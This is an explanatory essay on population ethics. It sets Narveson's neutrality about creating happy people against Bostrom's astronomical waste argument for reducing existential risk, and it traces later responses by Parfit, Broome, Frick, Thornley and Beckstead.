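# Narveson's neutrality about creating happy people and Bostrom's astronomical waste argument

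## Narveson's argument about having children and Bostrom's about settling space

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people will ever live, and which people. In most moral questions, these are fixed. A doctor choosing between two treatments can ask which is better for the patient, but a couple deciding whether to have a child cannot ask in the same way which option is better for the child, because under one option there is no child. It helps to separate existing people, who are alive when someone makes the choice, from extra people, who will exist only if the choice goes a certain way.

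The simplest theory of such choices is the total view, on which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, regardless of who has it or how many people share it. *Population axiology* (Greaves 2017) expresses the value of an outcome on this view as the number of people multiplied by their average well-being. On this view, adding a person with a good life makes the world better if nothing else changes. Neutrality is the contrary claim that adding such a person makes the world neither better nor worse in itself.

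The best-known defender of neutrality is the Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson, in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), a paper about whether anyone has a duty to have children. The most spectacular application of the total view is Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a paper about settling other star systems. Bostrom does not mention Narveson, but he needs a premise that Narveson argues against.

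### The missing term of comparison

In 1967 Narveson defended utilitarianism, the theory that morality is about promoting happiness. A common objection to the theory was that it obliges us to have every child we can whose life would hold more happiness than misery. Narveson thought this objection was sophistry. To show why, he first set aside every benefit that a child might bring to other people. If a couple knew that their son would bring peace to the world, they would have a good reason to have him, but that reason would be everyone else's happiness. The disputed question is whether the son's own happiness is a reason to have him.

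Narveson begins with a reading of the utilitarian principle. Bentham and Mill spoke of the greatest happiness of the greatest number, which he renders as "everyone should be as happy as possible". This is a claim about every person, so it is equivalent to saying that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. Read this way, the principle requires happiness for whoever exists but doesn't require that anyone exist, just as a rule that every dog on a train must have a ticket gives nobody a reason to bring a dog. A utilitarian can therefore escape the objection by adopting this reading, but doesn't have to adopt it, and a supporter of the total view will reject it.

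Narveson answers the objection that a happy child raises the general happiness. If N people have an average happiness of 1 and a couple has a child whose happiness is 2, the average rises to (N + 2)/(N + 1), which is 1.1 in a village of nine. In Narveson's reply, the king of a country named Fervia announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to increase greatly because a city of extremely happy Martians will become part of the country. The average does go up, but no Fervian who heard the announcement is any happier. The announcement sounded like good news only because "Fervians" meant one group at the start of the king's reasoning and a larger group at the end.

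The story works well against appeals to average happiness but is weaker against the total view, since the Martians were just as happy before the annexation. Annexing them leaves the total happiness in the universe unchanged, whereas the birth of a happy child increases it. Narveson therefore needs a reason to think that this new happiness is not an increase for anybody. He asks whether the child is happier as a result of being born. That would require the child to have been less happy before birth, when he did not exist. Nobody's happiness has therefore increased, and on a theory that grounds every moral reason in effects on people, there is no moral reason to have him.

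The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, in *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976), found two thoughts in this passage. The first is that there is nothing to compare a life with. If so, Parfit objected, saving a person's life does not benefit him either, because if he were dead he would be in no state at all, rather than a less happy one. The second is that there is nobody to make the comparison about. That is true if the couple does not conceive, so failing to conceive harms no one. But if they do conceive, the person exists, and Parfit saw no obstacle to saying that they have benefited him.

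Narveson's position is easier to defend here than Parfit allows. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, measures the harm of death by comparing the goodness of a person's whole life if it ends now with its goodness if it goes on. Because both are lives of the same person, the comparison can show that rescue benefits the man without assigning any value to non-existence. No such comparison is possible for the child, who has no life at all in one of the two outcomes. So one can hold that rescuing people benefits them and creating them does not. This leaves open whether creating people might be good in some way other than by benefiting someone.

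Narveson discusses a thought experiment by the Australian utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, in which one universe contains a million happy beings and another contains two million, all equally happy. Smart could not help preferring the larger. Narveson answers that this preference is a matter of taste, like a liking for big families. He argues that duties depend on the existence of people, and that a larger population means more duties, but nobody has a duty to create more duties. Similarly, the duty to keep our promises does not imply that we ought to make as many as possible.

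The analogy persuades only someone who already thinks that a happy life, like a kept promise, has value only because it satisfies a claim. In *Problems of Population Theory*, McMahan (1981) points out that the philosopher Gregory Kavka uses a similar analogy while granting that there is value in creating extra happy people, and that this concession destroys the analogy. Smart would readily make the same concession, since he liked the second universe for the happiness in it, not for the additional occasions for duty.

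### Why miserable children are different

Most people find it natural to think that we have reason not to create miserable people, but no reason to create happy people just because they would be happy. This pair of views is now called the Asymmetry, a name McMahan used for it. Narveson tried to derive both views from the logic of duties.

A general duty, he says, has the form "for every person x, if x is F, then x must be G". For example, if anyone is suffering, we should reduce that person's suffering. This is equivalent to saying that every person either is not F or is G, so we comply if nobody is suffering, or if somebody is and we help. We break the duty only if a real person is suffering and we fail to help. Suppose a couple, the Joneses, decline to have a son who would have been happy. They break no duty, because no son exists whose happiness they are neglecting. Another couple, the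 Smiths, have a child knowing that a hereditary disease will keep him in pain all his life. They do break a duty, because he exists and is miserable, and they could have prevented it.

The derivation is neat, but the Smiths give more trouble than Narveson admits. He grants that giving birth to someone does not inflict misery on him, for the same reason that it cannot make him happy. That leaves the duty to relieve suffering, which Narveson takes to be a duty to try. If the Smiths do everything medicine allows from the day of the birth, they are at fault only if the duty also tells them to prevent suffering by not creating the sufferer. A critic will then ask why happiness does not generate a matching duty. Narveson also notices that a duty to make everyone as happy as possible would forbid almost every birth, since hardly any child will be as happy as possible. He concludes that there is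 no such duty, which is awkward because he had interpreted the utilitarian principle in nearly those words a few pages earlier.

McMahan traced the difficulty with Narveson's theory, as revised by 1978, to its claim that conception neither benefits nor harms the person conceived. With that claim, the theory can explain why nobody need have happy children, but not why it is wrong to have miserable ones. McMahan suspected that Narveson was relying instead on the idea that an act is wrong only if it is worse for some actual person, present or future. This requires someone who can complain, such as the Smiths' child but not the son the Joneses never had. The idea yields the whole Asymmetry, but only if coming into existence can be bad for someone, which Narveson had denied. Philosophers have kept looking for a better foundation for the Asymmetry. Frick's 2014 Harvard dissertation, *Making People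 Happy, Not Making Happy People*, is a book-length defence of it and takes its title from Narveson.

Narveson thought that, in practice, people have a duty not to have children who would be miserable or who would substantially reduce other people's happiness. He could think of only one case in which there might be a duty to have children, which is when the existing population will suffer unless it grows. He ended the paper by claiming that, at least on utilitarian grounds, a universe containing people is not as such morally better than one containing none. We might prefer the universe with people, but he denied that this is a moral preference.

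### The slogan of 1973

Narveson returned to the subject in "Moral Problems of Population" (*The Monist*, 1973). The paper contains his best-known sentence, which Greaves quotes to introduce neutrality: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

In 1967 Narveson was mostly explaining what utilitarians are committed to. By 1973, on Parfit's account, he was mainly claiming that any principle about welfare should be person-affecting, like "it is better to do what affects people for the better", rather than impersonal, like "we ought to increase happiness". On a person-affecting view, an act is better or worse only through its effects on particular people. Narveson's view is the narrow kind, which does not count being created as a benefit. He adopted it partly because he found the total view repugnant; according to McMahan, he also coined the name "Total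 View". Parfit also credits him with two additions in the 1973 paper. Narveson states explicitly that future people have rights, and he allows that the mere addition of happy people who affect nobody else cannot make the world worse.

*Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations* (Arrhenius and Bykvist, 1995) quotes Narveson at length. He imagines people debating what sort of world is nicest. Some favour vast barren wastelands with a small and hardy population, and others favour many cities full of varied people. He agrees that the second world contains more happiness, but finds it odd to count that as a reason for thinking it morally better. In his view, we should promote people's happiness because they are people and that is how people should be treated, not because happiness is a nice thing to have around. He writes that "nobody misses anything" if a couple decides against having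 a child who would have been perfectly happy.

Broome calls the thought behind the slogan "the intuition of neutrality", and he separates two kinds of neutrality. Neutrality about duty means that it is neither true that you ought to add a person nor true that you ought not to. Neutrality about goodness means that a world with the extra person is neither better nor worse than the same world without her. Someone can accept the claim about duty and reject the claim about goodness by thinking that another happy child would make the world better, but that parents may still choose not to have one. Most of the 1967 paper is about duty, and only its remarks on Smart's universes and on an empty universe bear directly on goodness.

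Narveson himself later departed from his slogan on this point. In *Population and Having Children Now* (2017), written half a century after the slogan and after he had given up utilitarianism, he still insists that we confer nothing on people by creating them. But asked whether the happiness of the people we might create is in itself good, and so a reason for having them, he replies "of course!" He explains that good lives matter to parents and benevolent onlookers, and that more good people usually benefit everyone around them. He still holds that nobody may compel or forbid births for the sake of merely possible people. The argument from astronomical numbers is about goodness, and Narveson's later position is closer to neutrality about duty than to neutrality about goodness.

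### Bostrom's numbers

Bostrom starts from the idea that stars are burning now and nobody is using their energy. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people with lives worth living, so each year of delay in settling the reachable universe is a loss. Bostrom tries to estimate the minimum size of that loss.

Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10^13 stars. He cites an estimate, from work on advanced nanotechnology, that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform roughly 10^42 operations per second. A human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer. Together, these figures imply that the supercluster could support 10^38 simulated human minds at once (10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17). If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes about 10^38 lives. A century has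 about three billion seconds, so this is roughly 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29.

Bostrom gives a second calculation for readers who doubt that a computer could house a person. It assumes that each star supports 10^10 biological humans, somewhat more than the Earth does today. The supercluster would then hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would forgo more than ten trillion (10^13) of them. Bostrom says that the exact figures don't matter so long as they are huge. He also assumes that the lives would be worth living, and calls this a weak assumption because people commonly assume the same of lives today.

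Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology. A year earlier, in *Existential Risks*, he had defined an existential risk as a risk that intelligent life from Earth will be wiped out, or that its prospects will be cut down drastically and for good. Such a catastrophe could stop us from ever settling space, which would waste the whole of that future rather than the few years lost to delay.

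Bostrom claims that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, but doesn't show the arithmetic. If a settled universe would last T years and produce the same value v each year, raising the probability of settling it by one percentage point gains 0.01 × v × T. A delay of d years loses at most v × d. The two are equal when d = 0.01 × T. Galaxies last for billions of years, and even if T is only one billion, d is 10 million years. Because v cancels out, cutting the estimates of the supercluster's population by a factor of a trillion wouldn't change the result. Bostrom concludes that for standard utilitarians, the instruction to maximise expected well-being reduces to "Minimize existential risk!"

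This reasoning became one of the foundations of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a leading priority. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (2021), Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley defend strong longtermism, the view that in many situations the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the long-run future. They too begin from the astronomical number of people who could exist.

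### The premise in dispute

Narveson could accept all of Bostrom's figures. He could also accept that a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives, which is a large part of what longtermists argue for. In his 1967 paper, it makes no difference whether Jones lives now or in the future, as long as there is at some time a Jones for us to affect. Bostrom says his conclusion holds for any theory that adds up welfare across people, without counting anyone for less because others are happy too, and that does not discount the future. Narveson's theory can meet both conditions without implying Bostrom's conclusion, which is presumably why Bostrom discusses person-affecting views separately at the end of his paper.

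Bostrom states the premise that divides him from Narveson most plainly in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), where he assumes that the value of a life does not depend on "whether it already exists or is yet to be brought into existence". Narveson's slogan contradicts this assumption. Pummer argues in *Adding Happy People* (2016) that if morality favours making happy people, we have an overwhelmingly strong reason to have our descendants colonise other planets, but if Narveson is right, we have very little or no reason to do so.

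Pummer disagrees with Narveson. He imagines a button that would create billions of happy people on lush planets without making anyone worse off, and thinks it would be wrong not to press it. Narveson would say that pressing it is a matter of taste, and the example alone won't persuade anyone who already accepted that answer about Smart's two universes. Pummer's comparison with suffering is harder for Narveson to answer. Pummer argues that if adding suffering is bad wherever it occurs, adding happiness should be good wherever it occurs, and Narveson does want a moral reason against pressing a button that would create billions of people in agony.

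A simple sum shows how neutrality affects the case for preventing extinction. Let E stand for what existing people would lose if humanity died out, and X for the value of the extra people who would otherwise have lived. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth 0.01 × (E + X). Bostrom's 2003 paper supposes that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of about six billion people, which makes E 240 billion years of life. The most cautious estimate of X in his 2013 paper leaves out space settlement and minds run on computers. It assumes a billion people living on Earth at any one time for a billion years, which gives 10^16 lives of ordinary length, or about 10^18 years of life. Even on that estimate, X is about four million times as large as E.

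Neutrality sets X to zero. (Someone who also holds the Asymmetry must count any miserable future lives as a loss and can't offset them with happy ones, so for that person X may even be negative.) The ten trillion lives forgone in every second of delay no longer count as a loss. The exchange rate of 10 million years of delay for a percentage point of extinction risk no longer holds either, because both sides of it were measured in extra people. Neutrality doesn't change E. On Bostrom's figures, one percentage point of extinction risk still carries an expected loss of sixty million existing people, each with 40 years left to live.

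## Parfit's objection: choices that change who is born

Narveson argued that a happy child gains nothing by being born, because there is no other state in which that child was less happy. By the same reasoning, a child whose life is worth living but starts badly loses nothing by being born, if that child could not have existed without the bad start. Parfit's main objection to Narveson is that many of our choices, including most large public ones, affect later people in this way.

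### A child now or a different child later

In *The Non-Identity Problem*, Parfit (1984) describes a 14-year-old girl who chooses to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives him a bad start, which has bad effects throughout his life, though his life is worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Most people think it would have been better if she had waited. The natural explanation is that having her son at 14 was worse for him.

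That explanation is false. Every person grows from one particular egg and sperm, so a child conceived more than a month earlier or later would have been someone else. If the girl had waited, she would have had a different child, and her son would never have existed. Since his life is worth living, we can't say that waiting would have been better for him. Parfit calls this the non-identity problem.

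It is still true that the girl's child will have a better start if she waits, but "her child" here means whichever child she has. Parfit compares this to the remark that children are taller now than they were 100 years ago, which does not mean that any one child has grown over that time. Narveson could hardly object to this diagnosis, since he had already made the same one about the word "Fervians".

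On a narrow person-affecting view, the girl's decision made the outcome worse only if it was worse for somebody. It wasn't worse for her son, or for the child she would have had later, because that child doesn't exist. The girl and the people around her may well be worse off, but Parfit warned against relying on such side-effects, which can also favor the early birth. If the early birth suited everyone else, the narrow view would imply that it was no worse than waiting.

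### A policy that harms nobody

Parfit's 1976 paper applies this reasoning to a whole society, which must choose between two policies. Under the Short Term Policy, the quality of life will be slightly higher for about three generations, lower for the fourth, and much lower for several generations after that. The Long Term Policy avoids the decline. The choice also changes people's lives in other ways, such as whom they marry and when they conceive. These differences spread until nobody alive under one policy would have been born under the other. In 1984 Parfit guessed that this would take a century or two, and asked how many of us could claim we would have been born even if railways and cars had never existed.

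People alive today gain from the Short Term Policy. The fourth and later generations live much less well than other people would have lived in their place, but if their lives are worth living, they lose nothing, since they would not otherwise have existed. The narrow view therefore recommends the policy. This reasoning disturbed Parfit more than its conclusion did. Someone who cares less about the further future, or who puts her own children first, can still give some weight to a distant collapse in living standards, while the narrow view gives it none, however deep or predictable it is.

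### How much the cases prove

Both cases are strong evidence against the claim that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, but they don't show that adding happy people is good. The girl has one child either way, so we can't learn from her case whether two children would be better than one, or one better than none.

Principle Q, which Parfit proposed in 1984, has the same limit. It applies only when the same number of people will live in either of two outcomes, and it ranks the one in which people have a lower quality of life as worse. Q is implied by the total view, by the view that only average well-being matters, and by the rule that people who are going to have a child anyway should have the one who will be better off. These principles can rank outcomes differently when the number of people varies. Parfit left the choice among them to a theory he had not yet found, which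 he called Theory X.

Narveson included the modest rule in the 1978 revision of his theory. Parents may decide whether to have a child, but if they can choose between children they should have the happier one. McMahan objected that this rule can't come from a theory about effects on particular people, because when parents break it, nobody is worse off than they would otherwise have been. The non-identity problem therefore removes Narveson's argument for neutrality without refuting neutrality itself. Broome argues on other grounds that neutrality about goodness is inconsistent.

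### Counting existence as a benefit

In his unfinished paper *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), Parfit compares two women. Sarah knows that any child she has will die at 40 of a disease that causes no earlier trouble. Clare knows the same about any child she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will conceive a different child who will live to 80. Most people think that Sarah may have a child and that Clare ought to wait. Yet if Clare doesn't wait, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. So what makes Clare's act wrong must have something to do with the child she could have had instead, not with harming her actual child or violating his rights.

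Parfit says that a person who comes into existence with a life worth living receives an "existential benefit", a term he takes from McMahan. On his wide principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less than the other would have, even if the two outcomes benefit different people. If Clare doesn't wait, she will have a child who lives for 40 years, when she could have had a different child who would live for 80. She benefits someone, but less than she could have benefited someone else. Parfit makes the same judgement about a cheap energy policy whose effects on the climate kill many people centuries later. The policy isn't worse for the victims, who owe their existence to it, but it is much less good for people than the alternative.

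This abandons the premise Narveson had relied on since 1967, that nobody benefits from being created. Parfit denies that a benefit requires a worse alternative for the person who receives it. He says friendship is good in itself, not only by comparison with having no friends, and a good life is likewise good for the person who lives it. In his best argument, Sam will either exist and suffer for fifty years or never exist. Creating Sam would be bad for him, even though he would not be there to enjoy the alternative. Parfit argues that if creating someone can be bad for them without being worse for them than never existing, it can also be good for them without being better. A defender of the Asymmetry who accepts the claim about Sam needs another reason to deny that happy people benefit from being created.

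Even so, existential benefits don't settle how much it matters that there be more people. When the number of people is fixed and they all fare equally well, a greater total benefit also means a greater benefit for each person. When numbers vary, Parfit thinks both matter. His Wide Dual Principle says that an outcome is in one way better if people together benefit more, and in another way better if each person benefits more. He can therefore prefer a million people at a well-being level of 1,000 to a hundred billion people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living. The larger population has a hundred times the total benefit, but each person in it receives a thousandth as much, and here he gives more weight to the benefit per person.

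Of the two considerations, only the total benefit gives a reason to create extra people. Parfit imagines that everyone alive chooses to live for a thousand years at the cost of being unable to have children, so that human history ends when they die. Nobody is worse off, and if later generations would have had ordinary lifespans, each person also benefits more in the world where history stops. Parfit concludes that this would probably be very much worse than continuing, but his conclusion requires adding up the benefits to everyone who might have lived over the next million or billion years. Someone could agree with him about Clare and still refuse to add up those benefits.

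### The last one per cent

Parfit held this view of extinction long before he settled on the wide principle. In *Reasons and Persons*, which also contains the case of the girl, Parfit (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expects most people to think the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war is greater than the difference between the two wars. He thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater.

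Bostrom's figures from 2003 quantify the disagreement. If six billion people would each lose 40 years, existing people would lose about 238 billion years of life in the 99 per cent war and another 2.4 billion if the remaining one per cent were killed. If only existing people count, the first loss is 99 times as great as the second. But if extra people also count, at Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10^18 years of life, and humanity would recover fully from the 99 per cent war, then killing the last one per cent is about four million times as great a loss as everything before it.

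Narveson's view therefore agrees with what Parfit takes most people to believe, but it leaves out one of their likely reasons, the hardship of those born after the war. Recovery from a 99 per cent war would take centuries, and nearly everyone born in those centuries would never have existed if there had been peace. On a narrow view, their hardship does not make the war any worse. *High risk, low reward*, a paper that disputes the astronomical value of reducing existential risk, notes that besides the lost years of life, extinction would end every culture and family, along with all art and science, and a person who is neutral about extra people can care about those losses.

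### Narveson in 2017 and Frick's conditional reasons

In 2017 Narveson replied to Parfit's problem by distinguishing moral rules that society may enforce by punishment from those it may back only with praise and blame. A couple's decision about children falls under the first kind only if it harms actual people. He grants that parents might have a better experience of parenthood with a different child, and that this is a reason to think ahead. He also grants that we can compare how a child fares with how another child would have fared. But he doesn't think this comparison creates a duty to the child, so in his view the 14-year-old girl wrongs nobody merely by failing to wait.

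The position is consistent, but Narveson also denies that the prospect of a bad life can, by itself, rule out having a child. On his account, the parents of a badly off child act wrongly if they leave the burden to other people. He remarks in passing that the case is different when a baby will foreseeably have a horrible disease that soon kills it, but he doesn't explain why. His later view protects the freedom to have no children, but it gives little support to the other half of the Asymmetry, the reason not to create miserable people.

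Frick tries to keep both halves and also explain why the girl should wait. He argues that earlier theories failed because they restricted whose well-being matters, for example to people who will actually exist. McMahan had suspected that Narveson's theory was based on an idea of this kind. Frick tests the restriction to actual people with a choice between creating J, who will live in agony for 25 years, and K, who will live in agony for 50. Plainly we should create J. But under the restriction, if we create J, only J's suffering counts, so we should have created K, and if we create K, only K's counts, so we should have created J.

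Frick proposes to change our account of how well-being matters, rather than whose well-being matters. He rejects the total view's assumption that well-being is something to promote, and holds that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. On his view, we have reason to ensure that if a person exists, her life goes well. We comply if we create nobody or if we create someone whose life goes well, and this reason does not favor either option. We fail to comply if we create someone miserable. This yields the Asymmetry. It also resembles the logical form of duty that Narveson used in 1967, and both philosophers make the comparison with promises.

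The conditional reason alone, though, doesn't imply that the girl should wait. Her son's life is worth living, so she complies by having him. Requiring that his life be as good as possible wouldn't help, because waiting would not have given that particular boy a better one. Frick therefore adds a "selection requirement". Roughly, someone who is going to create one person or another has reason to choose the one whose life will go better. With this requirement, the girl and Clare should both wait, and Sarah may have her child.

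This is much the same rule that Narveson added in 1978, but Frick is more entitled to use it, since he doesn't claim that every moral reason is a reason to make someone better off than they would have been. His theory handles both problems, though it needs two principles and the total view needs only one.

It also implies that the girl may have no child, or wait and have the better-off child, but may not have her son now, even though his life would be worth living. Parfit describes a similar pattern in rescues. We may decline to save strangers at great risk to ourselves, but if we take the risk and could save two, it would be wrong to save only one. So the pattern alone is not an objection to Frick. But in the rescue we have a strong reason to save the strangers, which the risk outweighs, whereas Frick denies that a person's future happiness is any reason to create her.

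Frick argues that the Asymmetry is compatible with moral concern for humanity's long-term survival. He appeals to humanity's final value, meaning its value for its own sake. This value need not grow with the number of happy people, so it wouldn't support Bostrom's figures.

### Thornley's dilemma

Elliott Thornley, who defended strong longtermism with Greaves and MacAskill, argues against both kinds of defence in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* (2024). He targets neutrality about duty, the view that we may create happy people but need not. Some philosophers who accept it would let the girl have either child, which Thornley calls the narrow view. Others, including Frick, hold that if she is going to have one of them, it must be the better-off one, which he calls the wide view. His labels concern what we may do, not whether existence is a benefit.

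The numbers for his cases appear in a forum post that he signed with his initials, EJT's *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (2024). In Expanded Non-Identity there are three options:

| Option | Amy's well-being | Bobby's well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Create Amy alone | 1 | never exists |
| Create Bobby alone | never exists | 100 |
| Create both | 10 | 10 |

If it is impossible to create both children, a view that lets the girl have either child also permits creating Amy alone. If creating both becomes possible, every answer looks bad. If we may still create Amy alone, we may leave her at 1 when she could have had 10, with Bobby also having a good life, equal to hers. If we may create both, we may reduce Bobby from 100 to 10 just to add a mediocre life. If we may do neither, then adding an option that would be wrong to take has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was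 permissible before. Thornley compares this last result to an old anecdote in which the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie rather than blueberry, then switches to blueberry when he hears that there is also cherry.

The switch to Bobby is easier to defend than the switch to blueberry. When all three options are open, Amy can complain if she exists alone at 1, since she could have had 10. Bobby can complain if both exist, since he could have had 100. If Bobby exists alone, nobody can complain. Thornley can reply that Amy's complaint depends on an impermissible option, but these complaints do explain the strange result, and some philosophers will accept it.

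Frick's kind of view avoids this problem because it already rules out creating Amy alone instead of Bobby. Thornley's other case, Two-Shot Non-Identity, splits that choice into deciding whether to create Amy at level 1 and later deciding whether to create Bobby at level 100. Suppose it is permissible to create Amy and then decline to create Bobby. Thornley imagines that we do this by pulling two levers in turn. If someone lashes the levers together so that we must pull both or neither, pulling both becomes wrong, even though the results are the same.

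In the more damaging half of the argument, Thornley supposes instead that it is wrong to create Amy and then decline to create Bobby. Our duties then depend on choices we may have made decades ago. A woman who once declined to have a child at level 101 may be forbidden to have one at level 100, however wonderful that life would be. Frick could answer that past acts often change present duties, as promises do. But a promise gives someone a claim, and declining to have a child does not.

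Thornley concludes that neutrality about duty is false, and that when all else is equal we are required to create people who would have good lives. He argues that the interests of existing people already give us some reason to prevent human extinction this century, and that the prospect of happy future generations plausibly adds another, so individuals and governments should be doing more to prevent it. His cases better support the claim that this extra reason exists than any claim about how strong it is, because they involve only one or two possible people and no one else is made worse off. A duty to create happy people might be outweighed as soon as existing people had to make a serious sacrifice, and its strength might not grow in proportion to the number of people. Bostrom's conclusion requires the further premise that the value of good lives adds up across all the people who might live.

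## Can adding happy people be neutral? Broome, Beckstead and Greaves

Thornley's dilemma concerns duty, so someone could give up neutrality about duty and still think that extra happy people make the world no better. Broome argues that this view fails when an extra person could have either of two different lives.

### One daughter, two possible lives

Suppose a couple could have no child, have a daughter whose lifetime well-being would be 3, or have the same daughter with a lifetime well-being of 6. Nobody else is affected. If neutrality means that adding her is exactly as good as not adding her, then the worlds with her at 3 and at 6 are each as good as the world without her, and so as good as each other. But the world with her at 6 is better, since it is better for her and worse for nobody. At most one level of well-being can therefore be neutral in this sense. Adding a life above that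 level would improve the world and adding one below it would make the world worse, whereas Narveson's slogan was about happy people in general.

One way out is to deny that "equally good" carries over from one comparison to the next. The philosopher Larry Temkin has suggested that different considerations matter in different comparisons, so that even "better than" might run in a circle. Broome replied in *The Value of a Person* (1994), a symposium with Adam Morton, that "better" is the comparative of "good", and the comparative of a property can't run in a circle. He also gave a case that Temkin's suggestion doesn't explain. In the first outcome, Ann has a life at 1 and Ben has one at 3. In the second, Ann has a life at 2 and Ben never exists. In the third, Ann has a life at 3 and a newcomer, Cass, has one at 1. If we count only people who exist in both of the outcomes we are comparing, each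 step is an improvement for the same reason, which is that Ann gains. Yet the first and third outcomes both contain one life at 1 and one at 3, so they are equally good if it doesn't matter who lives which life. A strict follower of Narveson might reject that assumption, but the argument about the daughter doesn't need it.

### Greedy neutrality

A more promising reply is that the world with the daughter is neither better nor worse than the world without her, and not equally good either. Broome's model for this is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's, who had to choose between staying in France with a mother who needed him and leaving to join the Free French. Perhaps neither choice was better, but they weren't equal, since a slightly safer journey to Britain would not have settled the matter. In the same way, the daughter at 6 can be better than the daughter at 3 while neither can be ranked against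 no daughter at all. The contradiction disappears, but a new difficulty takes its place:

| Outcome | Existing person | Extra person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists |
| B | 5 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 6 |

C is better than B, because the extra person gains three units, the existing person loses only one, and the worse-off of the two is at 4 instead of 3. By neutrality, moving from A to B does not make the world worse. Moving from A to C can't make it worse either, because if C were worse than A, then B, which is worse than C, would also be worse than A. But the existing person is worse off in C than in A, and the only other change is the addition of a person, which was supposed to be neutral. We would expect a loss combined with a neutral change to make the world worse. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out harms and, in other examples, benefits.

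This neutrality can cancel very large benefits. Suppose that adding a person is neutral anywhere between level 1 and level 10. A natural way to make this precise is to treat each level in the range as the neutral one in turn, and to call an outcome better only if it is better whichever level is used. An extra life at level 5 then counts for anything from plus four to minus five. Now suppose extinction would deprive each of the eight billion people alive of half of a life at level 5, or 20 billion units in all. If we prevent it and more than four billion extra people live at level 5, they count as a loss of more than 20 billion units when the neutral level is 10, so preventing extinction is no longer better than letting it happen.

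This undermines the simple calculation in which neutrality sets the value of extra people to zero and leaves the loss to existing people unchanged, because the daughter example refutes the version of neutrality that sets the value at exactly zero. On the consistent version, the value of extra people is a range that widens with their number, and it can become so wide that even the deaths of everyone alive would not make extinction worse. Paying to prevent extinction would then be neither better nor worse than not paying, whether the payment was small or ruinous. Broome reaches the same result about climate change, which will kill tens of millions of people but will also change the size of every later generation. Greedy neutrality therefore implies that climate change is probably not bad. Broome finds this absurd and gives up neutrality about goodness.

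Greedy neutrality is not self-contradictory, and anyone who believes that some values can't be ranked already accepts that a modest loss may not settle which of two outcomes is better. But its defenders can't say both that the deaths of eight billion people would clearly make the world worse and that the missing births would make no difference.

Rejecting neutrality is not enough to establish Bostrom's conclusion either. Broome's argument leaves at most one level of wellbeing at which adding a person is neutral, and doesn't determine what that level is. On the total view it is zero. If it were 6, a future of 10^16 lives at level 5 would be an enormous loss, and extinction would prevent it. Broome says that the theory of population is too undeveloped for us to know even whether more people would be good or bad. He also suggests that we might be entitled to ignore effects on population when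 we make decisions about the climate, as a couple may when they decide whether to have a child. That is neutrality about duty, and Thornley's cases apply to it.

### A reduced weight for extra people

Someone persuaded that extra people must count for something may still want them to count for less than other people. Beckstead discusses views of this sort in a chapter of his doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), and sorts them by whom they treat as extra. Presentists treat anyone who doesn't exist now as extra, and actualists anyone who never will exist. Necessitarians include anyone whose existence depends on the choice, and comparativists anyone who exists in only one of the two outcomes being compared. Strict versions of these views ignore extra people, while moderate versions discount them. On asymmetric versions, people whose lives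 would not be worth living always count in full.

Beckstead argues against strict asymmetric views by imagining a mother who can give her child either a life that is certain to be neutral, or a 99.99 per cent chance of a flourishing life and a 0.01 per cent chance of one not worth living. If flourishing counts for nothing and misery counts in full, she should choose the neutral life, because the gamble can only make things worse. The same reasoning implies that extinction would be better than a future in which nearly everyone had an excellent life but a few suffered from a disease that made life not worth living.

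Moderate views avoid the worst of this, but Beckstead argues that no fixed weight fits all the cases. He borrows an example from Parfit in which one medical programme would treat a condition during pregnancy and another would advise women with a different condition to wait two months before conceiving. Either would mean a thousand fewer children with a certain disability. The programmes seem equally good, but the second works by changing which children are born, so it is only half as good if extra people have half weight. This case supports giving extra people a high weight. But a low weight is needed to explain why it seems better for a philanthropist to restore the sight of ten blind people than to pay for ten happy children to be born. If good extra lives have a weight of 5 per cent and bad ones count in full, a population with 95 per cent of people at plus 100 and 5 per cent at minus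 100 has an average value of 0.95 × 100 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 100, or −0.25, which makes it worse than an empty world. Beckstead admits that the philanthropist's choice is awkward for his own view, on which extra people count in full, but he thinks the other cases are worse for his opponents.

Whatever the right weight is, a discount has to be extreme to defeat an argument from very large numbers. Beckstead says shaping the far future would still be very important at a weight of 1 per cent. Even at one millionth of full weight, the 10^23 biological people in Bostrom's settled supercluster count as 10^17, about 12 million times as many as are alive today. The weight would have to fall below one in ten trillion for them to count for no more than the present population. The discount matters much more without space settlement. At one millionth, Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10^16 future lives on Earth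 counts as ten billion, not far from the number of people living now.

The multiplication also assumes that the weight stays the same however many people there are. If extra people matter less as their number grows, with an upper limit on what they can add, the argument may fail. Beckstead treats this as a separate objection and replies that its force depends on when humanity would approach the limit. If that happened within 100 million years, while we were still on Earth, later generations might add very little. If it took hundreds of trillions of years, the limit might hardly affect the value of the far future.

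### Lasting states of the world

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) try to avoid any premise about the value of extra people. They grant, in the spirit of a person-affecting approach, that early extinction is in itself at worst neutral. So they look for ways to affect the far future that don't depend on how many people live in it.

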